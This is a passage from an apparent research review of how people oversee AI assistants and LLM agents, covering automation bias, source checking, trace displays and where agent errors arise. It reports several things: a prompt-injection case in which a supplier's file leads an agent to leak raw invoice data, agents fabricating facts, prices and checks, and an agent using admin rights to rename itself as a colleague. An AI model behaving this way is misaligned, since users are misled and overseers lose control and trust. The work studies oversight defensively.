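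In the round with false answers, people who had not watched the relevant part of the video got only about 20 per cent of the questions right. With the longer videos, people who skipped that part and had no assistant got about half right, so the false answers were worse than no help. People who had watched the relevant part scored only 5 to 9 percentage points lower than people without an assistant. But people answered 45 per cent of the questions about short videos and 60 per cent of those about longer ones without watching the relevant part. Their confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5 whether the assistant was helpful, deceptive or absent.

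People decided for themselves whether to watch, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. The false answers did arouse some suspicion. With short videos, people questioned the assistant and then checked the video for 8 per cent of answers when the assistant was helpful and 16 per cent when it was deceptive. With longer videos, the shares were 10 and 14 per cent. Over the three rounds, though, people generally watched less and asked the assistant more, much as Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency predicts.

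Having the source on screen helps less when reading it takes skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing ratings that they believed came from an AI product. When the supposed AI rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones, although the image was in front of them. The experiment did not involve a language model, but it suggests that experts who have the evidence on screen will not always trust it over the machine. Checking a date on the first page of a contract is easier than reading a mammogram, but someone still has to open the contract.

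### Evidence, explanations and verdicts

If people won't watch a five-minute video, a designer could show them extracts from the source. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared showing people extracts with showing them a model's explanation of those extracts. Eighty online workers, in five groups of 16, judged whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. GPT-3.5 read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and wrote a short explanation that included its verdict. The table shows the percentage of the workers' judgements that were correct, split by whether GPT-3.5's verdict was right.

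| What people saw with the claim | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 49 |
| The ten passages | 79 | 54 |
| The model's explanation | 87 | 35 |
| The passages and the explanation | 87 | 43 |
| Two explanations, one for and one against | 73 | 56 |

Across all the claims, people were about equally accurate with the passages (73 per cent correct) and the explanation (74 per cent), but reading the explanation took one minute instead of two and a half. When the explanation was wrong, accuracy was 35 per cent for people who read it alone and 54 per cent for people who read only the passages. Adding the passages to a wrong explanation raised accuracy to 43 per cent, which was not a significant improvement and was still below the result for the passages alone. People given both spent as long on each claim as those given only the passages, so they had apparently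 read the passages.

Si and colleagues also asked people how they had reached their judgements. When people who had only the explanation correctly overruled the model, their most common reason, in 41 per cent of cases, was that the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation called a claim false but then confirmed it by stating that the politician Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. People who had the passages mostly relied on them when they overruled the model. Looking for contradictions in an explanation corresponds to reading a trace for inconsistencies, so it would miss an error like the superseded contract.

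In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind repeated the comparison with a more capable assistant. They had people check sentences that Gemini had written. The assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Ten groups, averaging about 72 people each, saw different parts of its work or none of it. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Its verdicts on these were right only about 60 per cent of the time.

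Showing people only search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71 to 79 per cent when the assistant's verdict was right, and did no detectable harm when it was wrong (64 per cent, against 62 without help). Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86 per cent when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided checkers when it was wrong. The best arrangement let the assistant decide the cases where its confidence was high and gave the rest to several people who saw only the evidence. This arrangement was right 91.3 per cent of the time, compared with 87.7 per cent for the assistant alone.

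This resembles the older laboratory finding that help with an early stage is safer than help with a later one, but it doesn't show what people do when the evidence itself is bad. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the verdict was wrong, and they point out that the quotations may have been sound even then. Their result therefore shows only that good evidence protects people from a bad conclusion. Once the checkers had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the version with reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone.

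Explanations may be more useful to people who can test them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. Those who also read step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 were 12 percentage points more accurate than those without help. A diagnosis without an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy, nor did a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning gave the same answer about 30 per cent of the time, while those who saw the ranked list gave its top diagnosis between 63 and 80 per cent of the time.

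A radiologist can compare each step of the model's reasoning with the scan, which Si's online workers couldn't do with an explanation alone. This advantage is uncertain because the model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. In cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit from the reasoning. They also counted any matching diagnosis as following the model, although a radiologist might have made the same mistake without the model.

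### How often people open the sources

In the invented example of 1,000 agent runs, the supervisor opens the source data in 20 per cent of runs. People who use chatbots and search engines open sources less often. Google puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above some of its search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which used browsing records from a panel of users, found that 1 per cent of visits to pages with such a summary led to a click on a source it cited. People ended their browsing session after 26 per cent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 per cent for pages without one, though the two kinds of page probably answered different kinds of question.

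Chatbot users check references a little more often. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over about 22 per cent of ChatGPT's references and clicked on about 12 per cent, the highest rates for any chatbot tested. Users were highly satisfied even with chatbots whose references were less accurate. If the supervisor in the invented example opened the sources in 12 per cent of runs, they would catch about 5 of the 50 acquisition errors, down from 9.

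These figures come from everyday questions, where a mistake may have no consequences for the reader. A manager who is about to cancel a contract has more reason to check the sources. But a source can make an answer more convincing even if nobody opens it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, gave people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although they may have checked because they already had doubts. A file name at the foot of an agent's summary might reassure a manager in the same way, even if the file is for the wrong contract.

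*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in their own answers. People who checked the sources were better at telling when to rely on the AI, but they still sometimes accepted wrong answers.

### What the sources and summaries leave out

A person who opens every source can still miss evidence that the machine never found. The fact-checking data of Si and colleagues allow a rough test of this. For 37 of the 200 claims, the ten passages lacked some of the evidence needed to judge the claim. People who read the passages were much less accurate on those claims, with or without the model's explanation. People who saw only the claim were no less accurate on them, which suggests that the drop came from the missing evidence and not from harder claims. The model's accuracy also fell, from 80 to 68 per cent. The gaps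 were not assigned at random, so this is weaker evidence than a planned comparison, but it is the closest these experiments come to giving a manager only the 2023 contract.

One participant's comment shows how easily people can misread missing evidence. The participant accepted the false claim that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times, despite finding only a couple of tours in the passages and noting that nothing mentioned eleven. The model had correctly explained that the claim was unsupported.

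Omissions are also common in summaries of complete records. In *OmitEHR* (2026), software searched patients' records to list possible omissions from 25 hospital summaries written by a language model, and two clinicians reviewed the lists. Both clinicians confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. But they often disagreed about which omissions mattered. At least one of them accepted 141 of the 250 candidates, and both accepted only 71. A supervisor who checks a summary for completeness therefore has no fixed standard to apply, unlike one who checks whether a number is correct. Because the clinicians were given lists of candidates, the experiment doesn't show how many omissions they would have noticed by themselves.

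*For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing. It also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, a much better result than checking achieved in most of the experiments above. One possible reason is that clinicians who edit notes of their own consultations can check them against their memory of the conversation, which doesn't depend on the software. A colleague who reads the same note a month later can't check it this way.

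### Flagging a risk or recommending an action

The most direct comparison between information analysis and action selection used a small, old model. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. They were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent.

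The researchers had trained one version of GPT-2 to suggest calling the police more often when the man was African-American or Muslim. Some participants saw its output as a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag for risk of violence in exactly the cases where the first group was advised to call the police. Both groups therefore received the same errors, the first as advice and the second as a description.

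People without the model showed no detectable bias. When the model gave biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. The corresponding ratios for the other participants were 1.55 and 1.72. Biased flags produced no significant difference in any of these comparisons. A biased recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that a clinician would do so, while a biased flag had no measurable effect on those odds.

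This result repeats the older finding more cleanly than the icing experiment did, because only the wording changed. The two formats differ more clearly in how much people followed the model than in racial bias. Among clinicians, the 95 per cent confidence interval for African-American men runs from 1.06 to 2.25 with recommendations and from 0.76 to 1.65 with flags, so the intervals overlap widely. The weaker influence of flags also has a drawback, because people who weren't clinicians largely ignored the unbiased flags as well. Ignoring all of a machine's warnings protects people from the wrong ones, but it also means they don't benefit from the right ones.

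Everyone in this experiment could read the whole call summary. Adam and colleagues put the error in the model's interpretation of the summary, and people who saw the flags could still form their own interpretation. If the model had written the summary and had invented a threat or left out that the man was calm, participants would have had no other account of the call to check it against.

More recent work with physicians has mostly tested wrong diagnoses, which are errors at the information-analysis stage. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70 per cent of them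 did. Physicians whose GPT-4o answers contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, despite their training and their freedom to ignore the model.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a trial in real clinics. Some physicians received a chatbot's assessment of a patient and others did not. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the two groups' clinical notes apart, so the physicians were evidently not copying the assessments wholesale. But they also examined the patients themselves, and the researchers planted no errors in the assessments, so the trial can't show whether the physicians would have caught a wrong one.

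### What changes when people see only the model's version

When people can see and use the evidence, the newer experiments repeat the older pattern. Adam's participants resisted the biased flags but not the recommendations, and Jain's fact-checkers did better with quotations than with verdicts. The results differ when people see only the model's account. All 27 people who got a wrong answer about the SUVs then chose the wrong car, although the choice was formally theirs. The assistant in the video experiment made no recommendation, yet people who relied on its false answers did worse than people without one. Leaving the decision to a person offers little protection if the decision follows automatically from a fact that the person hasn't checked. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that people defer to an algorithm more as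 its output becomes harder to verify independently.

These experiments don't show that wrong information does more harm than a wrong recommendation. None of them puts both kinds of error in the same task and varies whether people can open the sources. Their results can't be compared with each other to settle the question, because 20 per cent accuracy on questions about a video and an odds ratio for calling the police are on different scales.

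The licence task would make a suitable experiment. Some participants would get a summary based on the 2023 contract and a recommendation that follows from it. Others would get a correct summary of the 2025 contract and a recommendation to cancel anyway. Only half of each group could open the shared drive. It is hard to predict how many people with access would open the drive, and whether they would look beyond the file the summary cites.

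## Experiments with people supervising language-model agents

Unlike someone checking a chatbot's answer, someone supervising an agent may have to review dozens of searches, clicks and intermediate conclusions, often after the agent has finished. Since 2025, several research groups have run experiments on how people do this. Their participants missed many errors, both in what the agent had read and in what it chose to do.

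### What people missed

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Magentic-UI shows users the agent's plan, a written account of each step, screenshots and, during the run, the live browser.

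In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once: put a pizza in an online basket, list the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, so the results reflect what the person and agent did together. One of nine completed pizza attempts was wrong, as were five of ten recipe attempts and ten of twelve aquarium attempts.

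The most common error in the aquarium task, made in six attempts, was estimating the youth ticket price when the agent couldn't find it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

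Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't sort these errors by stage, but most of those they describe are acquisition errors. A guessed price is invented source data. In most of the wrong recipe attempts, the agent never scrolled down to the section that listed appetisers, so it missed source data on a page it had already opened. The assumption about residency is an error only if the family lives in Washington, and it would then be an acquisition error. The pizza error came later, at action implementation. The agent's log recorded three items added to the basket and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

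None of these is clearly a wrong choice made on good information, so the study can't show whether people would have caught such choices more often than they caught the guesses. Four participants looked mainly at the final answer, and another four looked further only if something in the answer seemed unlikely. A guessed ticket price close to the real one wouldn't prompt them to look further. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

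Participants also disagreed about the right answer. Ticket prices varied by day, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. An agent that picks one of these without saying so may give an answer that only some supervisors consider right.

People can miss a wrong choice too, even when they have all the information they need to recognise it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 online participants used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. One task was to plan a week in Japan that included a list of sights, a visit to the Nara deer park on 4 October and hotels under a price limit. The agent's plan was correct, but when choosing between itineraries, it usually picked one that didn't match the request.

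This is an action-selection error, because the request gave the agent all the information it needed. About half the participants reviewed each action before the agent took it, and could approve, comment on or replace it. Their runs succeeded 22 or 23 per cent of the time, compared with 3 to 6 per cent for participants who had no say over individual actions. Reviewing each action therefore helped, but more than three-quarters of the reviewed runs still failed, even though participants could check the itinerary against the request.

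Some of those participants may have noticed the mismatch and failed to fix it, so 22 per cent isn't a detection rate. Still, it is far below the 60 per cent assumed for bad choices in the invented example of 1,000 runs. Matching an itinerary to a long list of wishes takes more patience than comparing a 3 per cent rise with a 10 per cent limit, and real requests are often more like the trip to Japan.

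### Redesigning the trace

If people miss errors because traces are long and tedious, a better display might help. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to imagine that they had returned to a finished task and had to decide whether the agent's answer was right. Eight of the 12 had also taken part in the first study. The researchers made three displays by hand:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
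- The citation display justified the answer in a few sentences, with links to the relevant screenshots.
- The specification listed what a right answer had to satisfy, with a tick for each requirement the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 9 times out of 23 (39 per cent) with the flowchart, 12 out of 23 (52 per cent) with the citations and 15 out of 23 (65 per cent) with the specification. Each display was used with a different pair of wrong answers, so the specification's pair may have been easier to judge. People also spent longer with the specification, almost nine minutes per answer compared with about six and a half with each of the other displays.

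People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart, which shows little but the process, did worst. We would expect this for acquisition errors, given the argument about the chain from world to action. Searching the aquarium's site, finding the prices and multiplying by four is a sensible way to answer the question, and it remains sensible if one of the prices is made up.

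The list of assumptions addresses this problem more directly, because it can show people choices the agent made without asking. Participants liked it, and two used it to find errors. One preferred the specification because it showed what the agent could not find. But all three displays were based on the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the specification also marked it as met. One participant complained about following an agent's citations: "We can only validate by the path they go through".

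In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full trace, with links from each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four finished answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

The results are in Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

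g = J × (average with the new display − average with the old one) / standard deviation

J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples' tendency to exaggerate differences. For example, people who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 271 seconds with the old display and 230 with the new one. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 gives −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

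That improvement applies only to errors people found. Across all answers, the new display saved about 12 seconds (g = −0.29). Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent (g = 0.18), which the researchers didn't consider meaningful. When people missed an error, they were more confident in their judgement with the new display, averaging 4.8 rather than 3.6 on a seven-point scale (g = 0.85). With so few participants, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide. Those for time and accuracy include zero, and the one for confidence when people missed an error runs from 0.01 to 1.88.

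The published averages also imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly only because people rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one. The redesign therefore made people faster and more confident but did not help them catch more errors.

All eight tasks were questions to answer from the web, so they mostly tested information acquisition and analysis. Participants tended to check the parts they could verify conclusively, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Every participant thought the agent hadn't searched thoroughly enough on at least one task. One said they could check individual facts but had to trust that the search was complete. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the column of green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence.

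### When the record contains the evidence

A display is more likely to help people catch a mistake when the record contains evidence of it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with requests for approval in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a supplier's file leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. Several steps later, the agent asks permission to send that report to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request itself is wrong.

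Eighty volunteers each saw one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. Two of the displays contained the same facts. The consequence display linked the earlier steps to the pending step in a single statement, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

| Display | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical decision time |
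|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more of the record. Rearranging the record may have helped further, but the estimated gain of 7.9 percentage points has a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 3.8 to a gain of 19.7. The consequence statement made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display.

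These results support the view that a supervisor can catch errors by comparing an action with the record and the instructions, but they also show that the comparison is unreliable. People who had the original instruction and a complete log still approved almost a third of the forbidden requests. The displays showed the record accurately, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when an agent has read the wrong file.

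The consequence statements were also always correct. In a separate test without participants, the monitoring software that writes them detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported the other six as undetermined. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong statement could cause the automation bias it is supposed to prevent, and they call for a study with deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries. Such a study would come close to testing acquisition errors, especially if the summaries left out a source.

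The same idea could help the manager in the licence task if the software also recorded what the agent had found but not opened. A request to cancel could then include one sentence showing the manager that the agent relied on a 2023 contract and that the search also returned a 2025 contract from the same vendor. This would not help if the search had never returned the newer contract.

### Checking the plan, the steps or the result

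Other experiments vary when a person steps in. In He and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants could edit the agent's plan before it started, and half could review its actions as it worked. The two halves were chosen independently, so some participants could do both and others neither. The agent used GPT-3.5, already an old model at the time.

Editing the plan helped in a task that involved two currency exchanges. The plan put both in one step, but the software turned each step into a single action, so the agent made only one exchange. Every run failed when participants couldn't edit the plan, and 10 to 13 per cent succeeded when they could. Reviewing the actions didn't help participants who couldn't edit the plan, because the missing exchange never came up for approval and they had no way to add it. An agent can therefore leave something out when it plans as well as when it reads,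 and a person who only approves proposed actions will have trouble seeing either omission.

Editing also damaged good plans. The agent's plan for setting an alarm was correct, but the success rate fell from about 92 to 79 per cent when participants could change it. Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement made people better at telling when to trust the agent. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, only 3 to 21 per cent distrusted each of the three flawed ones. Several participants said the plans looked good. People who took part in planning and execution also reported more mental effort and less confidence.

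In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied where a correction is most useful in an automated research system that takes an idea, reads the literature, runs experiments and writes a paper. They ran the system on ten machine-learning topics and inserted expert guidance at different stages. Because the guidance was scripted, the study did not test whether a person would notice that a correction was needed.

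Early guidance covered the choice of literature, the hypotheses and the design of the experiment, while late guidance covered the analysis of results, the draft and the final quality check. Liu and colleagues report average scores only for runs that produced a valid paper, which makes late guidance look better than early guidance, but that advantage disappears when accepted papers are counted across all ten topics.

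| Guidance | Valid papers | Average score out of 10 | Accepted papers out of 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Early only | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Late only | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Early and late | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| At every stage | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

The combination did much better than either half alone, though it also included twice as many interventions. Liu and colleagues think guidance at every stage did worse because it consisted mostly of routine approvals, which added noise. With ten topics, some of these differences could be due to chance. Early guidance also mixed different information-processing stages, since choosing which papers to read is information acquisition and designing an experiment is closer to action selection.

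One topic shows why late checks may not be enough. The system compared eight methods of testing a statistical model and got exactly zero for all of them, because the experiment had failed to distinguish between the methods. Its automatic check compared the numbers in the paper with the experiment's log and passed them, since the zeros were real measurements. With guidance to check that the methods gave different results, the system produced a usable comparison. A late reviewer could have seen that the paper didn't answer its question, but couldn't have supplied the missing evidence without rerunning the experiment.

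In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) model the timing of checks mathematically. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. The participants commonly looked at the result, searched the history from the start for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and then waited while it redid the work. This process takes longest when people check only at the end, but stopping after every step wastes time checking correct steps.

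Suppose that a person has confirmed everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is then

T(i, j) = c + P × V(j) + Σ q(m) × [d(m) + f + r(m) + V(m − 1)]

Here c is the time for the check, P is the probability that every step since i is right, and V(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from step j. The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, and q(m) is the probability that the first mistake is at step m. If it is, the person spends d(m) finding the mistake and f explaining the correction, the agent spends r(m) redoing the work, and the task continues from the last good step. The program works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected time.

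In one example, five steps have success chances of 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 per cent. Checking, diagnosing and redoing a step all take the same time. Once the person has confirmed the first step, the program places checks after the second, third and fifth. It skips the fourth because stopping there would take more time, on average, than it saved.

Zhou and colleagues tested this schedule with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The researchers planted mistakes based on real agent failures, such as picking up a tomato instead of an onion. People took 229 seconds on average with the scheduled checks, 13.5 per cent less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. The scheduled checks saved about 29 per cent of the time when the mistake came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but took 4.5 per cent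 longer when it came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the scheduled checks.

Although acquisition errors tend to come early, since an agent usually has to read something before it can act on it, this result does not by itself favour checking what the agent reads. The experiment varied when in the task the mistake came, not the stage of information processing at which it occurred. A wrong ingredient, for example, is a visible mistake whether the agent picks it up at the second step or the twelfth.

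The formula also assumes that a check always exposes an error. After a person confirms a step, the program treats everything before it as correct and limits any later search to the steps after it. If the manager in the licence task confirmed that the agent had read "the vendor's contract", the program would treat the 2023 file as correct. When the cancellation later looked wrong, the manager would search only the steps after the one that caused the mistake. An early check is useful only if it lets people see the error, so this one would have to show the manager that another contract had superseded the 2023 one.

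In Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 runs. In three of those runs, all in the cooking game, they could see that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first mistake, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself. As a result, they couldn't tell the agent what to fix.

### Attention that follows the agent

A supervisor with access to the sources may still look only where the agent looked. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied websites with dark patterns, designs that manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks on such sites and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. They could pause a recording, show approval by letting it continue, or show disagreement by skipping ahead.

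Tang and colleagues write that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised the agent, but their table shows an improvement in ten tasks, no change in four where everyone avoided the manipulation with or without the agent, and a worse result in two. Much of the improvement came from caution. People often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, even though they hadn't identified the trick. Participants had nothing to lose by stopping a recording, but someone who needs the task done may be less willing to stop the agent. The comparison was with people working alone, so some of the improvement may also come from the agent's own resistance to the manipulation.

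Supervision helped much more with some patterns than others. When a site had harmful options already selected, 33 per cent of people working alone avoided them, compared with 80 per cent of people supervising an agent. When a site hid important information, the figures were 20 and 33 per cent. An agent has to either leave or change a preselected option, but it may never look where information is hidden. This fits the view that acquisition errors are harder to catch. But only 10 to 12 people saw each pattern in each condition, and hidden information was hard to find even without an agent.

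The interviews give clearer evidence that supervising narrowed people's attention. Four participants said they had looked only at the product the agent selected. Two inspected the one browser tab the agent had opened and missed the alternatives in other tabs. One accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags and realised they might be too small only when revisiting the site. Another said of the products the agent had not chosen, "I did not even see other ones".

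This resembles the older experiments in which a computer marked some military targets and people overlooked the unmarked ones. Anyone who looked could have seen the other products, just as the manager can see the 2025 contract. Giving supervisors access to the source data may therefore not help much unless the display also draws their attention to the data the agent didn't use.

Thirteen of the 22 participants also said they had to infer the agent's reasons for its actions, for instance by assuming that it had picked the cheapest item. Most participants were happy to let the agent find information and fill in forms, but wanted to make choices about money themselves. This arrangement keeps people involved in action selection but leaves information acquisition to the agent, and a mistake at that stage would lead people to make a bad choice themselves.

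### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments compares how often people catch matched acquisition and action-selection errors planted in the same agent task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues mostly observed acquisition errors, while the agent in He and colleagues' experiment failed mostly in planning and acting. The 13 of 24 wrong answers that people caught in one experiment and the 22 per cent success rate in the other are not directly comparable, because the tasks, people and measures differed.

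Researchers could use the licence task to make the comparison. Each participant would review an agent's finished but unsent notices to a series of vendors. Most of the runs would be correct, and one would contain a planted error.

| Run | Contract the agent reads | Price rise it reports | Action it proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct renewal | Current | 3 per cent | Renew |
| Correct cancellation | Current | 20 per cent | Cancel |
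| Wrong file | Superseded | 20 per cent | Cancel |
| Misread clause | Current | 20 per cent, when the contract says 3 | Cancel |
| Wrong choice | Current | 3 per cent | Cancel |

The three faulty runs end in the same wrong notice, so their consequences are equal. The correct cancellations are necessary because without them people could catch every error by objecting to every cancellation. Opening the wrong file and misreading a clause are both acquisition errors, but someone who opens the file the agent cites can discover only the misreading, because only in that run is the cited file the current contract.

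Researchers would then vary what people can see. One group would have only the trace, another could also open the cited contract, and a third would also see a list of files that the agent found but didn't open. If the argument about the chain from world to action is right, people with only the trace should catch the wrong choice far more often than either acquisition error. Opening the cited contract should help with the misread clause, and only the list of unopened files should help much with the wrong file. If people with only the trace miss the wrong choice as often as the acquisition errors, the inconsistency it leaves in the trace is less useful than expected.

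The hardest part is matching the errors for difficulty. Comparing a subtle error in a contract date with a blatantly wrong decision would bias the result towards finding earlier-stage failures harder to oversee, while comparing an obvious date error with a mistake in applying a complicated rule would bias it the other way. A preliminary test could give people all the relevant documents, tell them where to look and measure how often they recognise each error. Researchers would then keep only pairs of errors that people recognise about equally often. They should also repeat the comparison with a vaguer instruction, such as "renew whatever is still worth the money".

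Errors need to be rare, too. Half of the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study were wrong, as were half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. People who meet that many errors have good reason to be suspicious, while an office worker with a mostly reliable agent does not. Planting one error per person avoids this problem but requires many people. Suppose that supervisors really catch 60 per cent of wrong choices and 45 per cent of wrong files. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of people needed for each error is about

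7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

With three kinds of error and three levels of access, the experiment would need around 1,530 people. That is feasible with online participants, though they wouldn't have a manager's knowledge of the company's contracts. A smaller study of professional contract managers could test how much that knowledge helps.

Counting the errors people catch is not enough, because someone who rejects every notice catches every error. Researchers can correct for this with d′, which compares how often people reject wrong notices with how often they reject right ones. It is z(share of wrong notices rejected) − z(share of right notices rejected), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A group that rejects 60 per cent of wrong notices and 10 per cent of right ones scores about 1.5. A group that rejects 70 per cent of wrong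 notices and 30 per cent of right ones catches more errors but scores only about 1.0. Participants should also say what went wrong and correct it, so that researchers can tell whether participants found the cause.

This design compares errors made by an agent that does the whole job. The case against automating action selection also implies that people who still choose for themselves will be better at noticing bad information. To test this, another group would receive the same summaries, including the one based on the superseded contract, and decide whether to renew. If they catch the wrong file more often than people who review the agent's decision, keeping the choice gives them some protection against acquisition errors. If they instead apply the 10 per cent rule to the wrong figure and cancel, they are making the same mistake as the agent.

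## Where errors enter in agent runs and how long they stay hidden

Researchers have not yet run an experiment with matched errors, but they have collected records of thousands of agent runs, many of which failed. From these records they can work out at which step a run went wrong, what the agent did next, and whether anything in the trace contradicted the mistake. Most of the runs had no human supervisor, so the records show what a person could have found in the trace, but not whether anyone would have.

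### Early steps and early stages

Most of these studies report the step at which an error occurred, but an early step isn't necessarily an early stage of information processing. For example, an agent may choose an action at step 2, before it has read anything, and open a misleading file at step 40.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a run in which a wrong action led to a false belief. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. With administrator rights in the company chat, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else, believing it had asked Alex, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for Alex's reply. A supervisor who checked at turn 50 would have seen an agent waiting for an answer, which is normal.

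### The origins of 95 failures

Wang and colleagues looked for the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at research questions. A separate instance of Anthropic's model Claude read each run in full, filled in 38 annotation fields and identified the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure.

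In the Who&When runs, the median fault entered 18 per cent of the way through. Looking for the earliest fault favours early steps, but the results can be checked against the decisive mistake that human annotators had already marked in each run. Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 52 of 88 runs. In 37 runs, Claude placed the origin earlier than the annotators did, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the agents later acted on.

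The categories don't correspond exactly to the four stages. The last column gives the closest match.

| Kind of fault | Share of runs | Closest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 42% | Action selection, or acquisition if the decision was where to look |
| Fabricated fact, result or check | 26% | Acquisition, if the agent invented source data |
| Misread or dropped observation | 11% | Acquisition, sometimes analysis |
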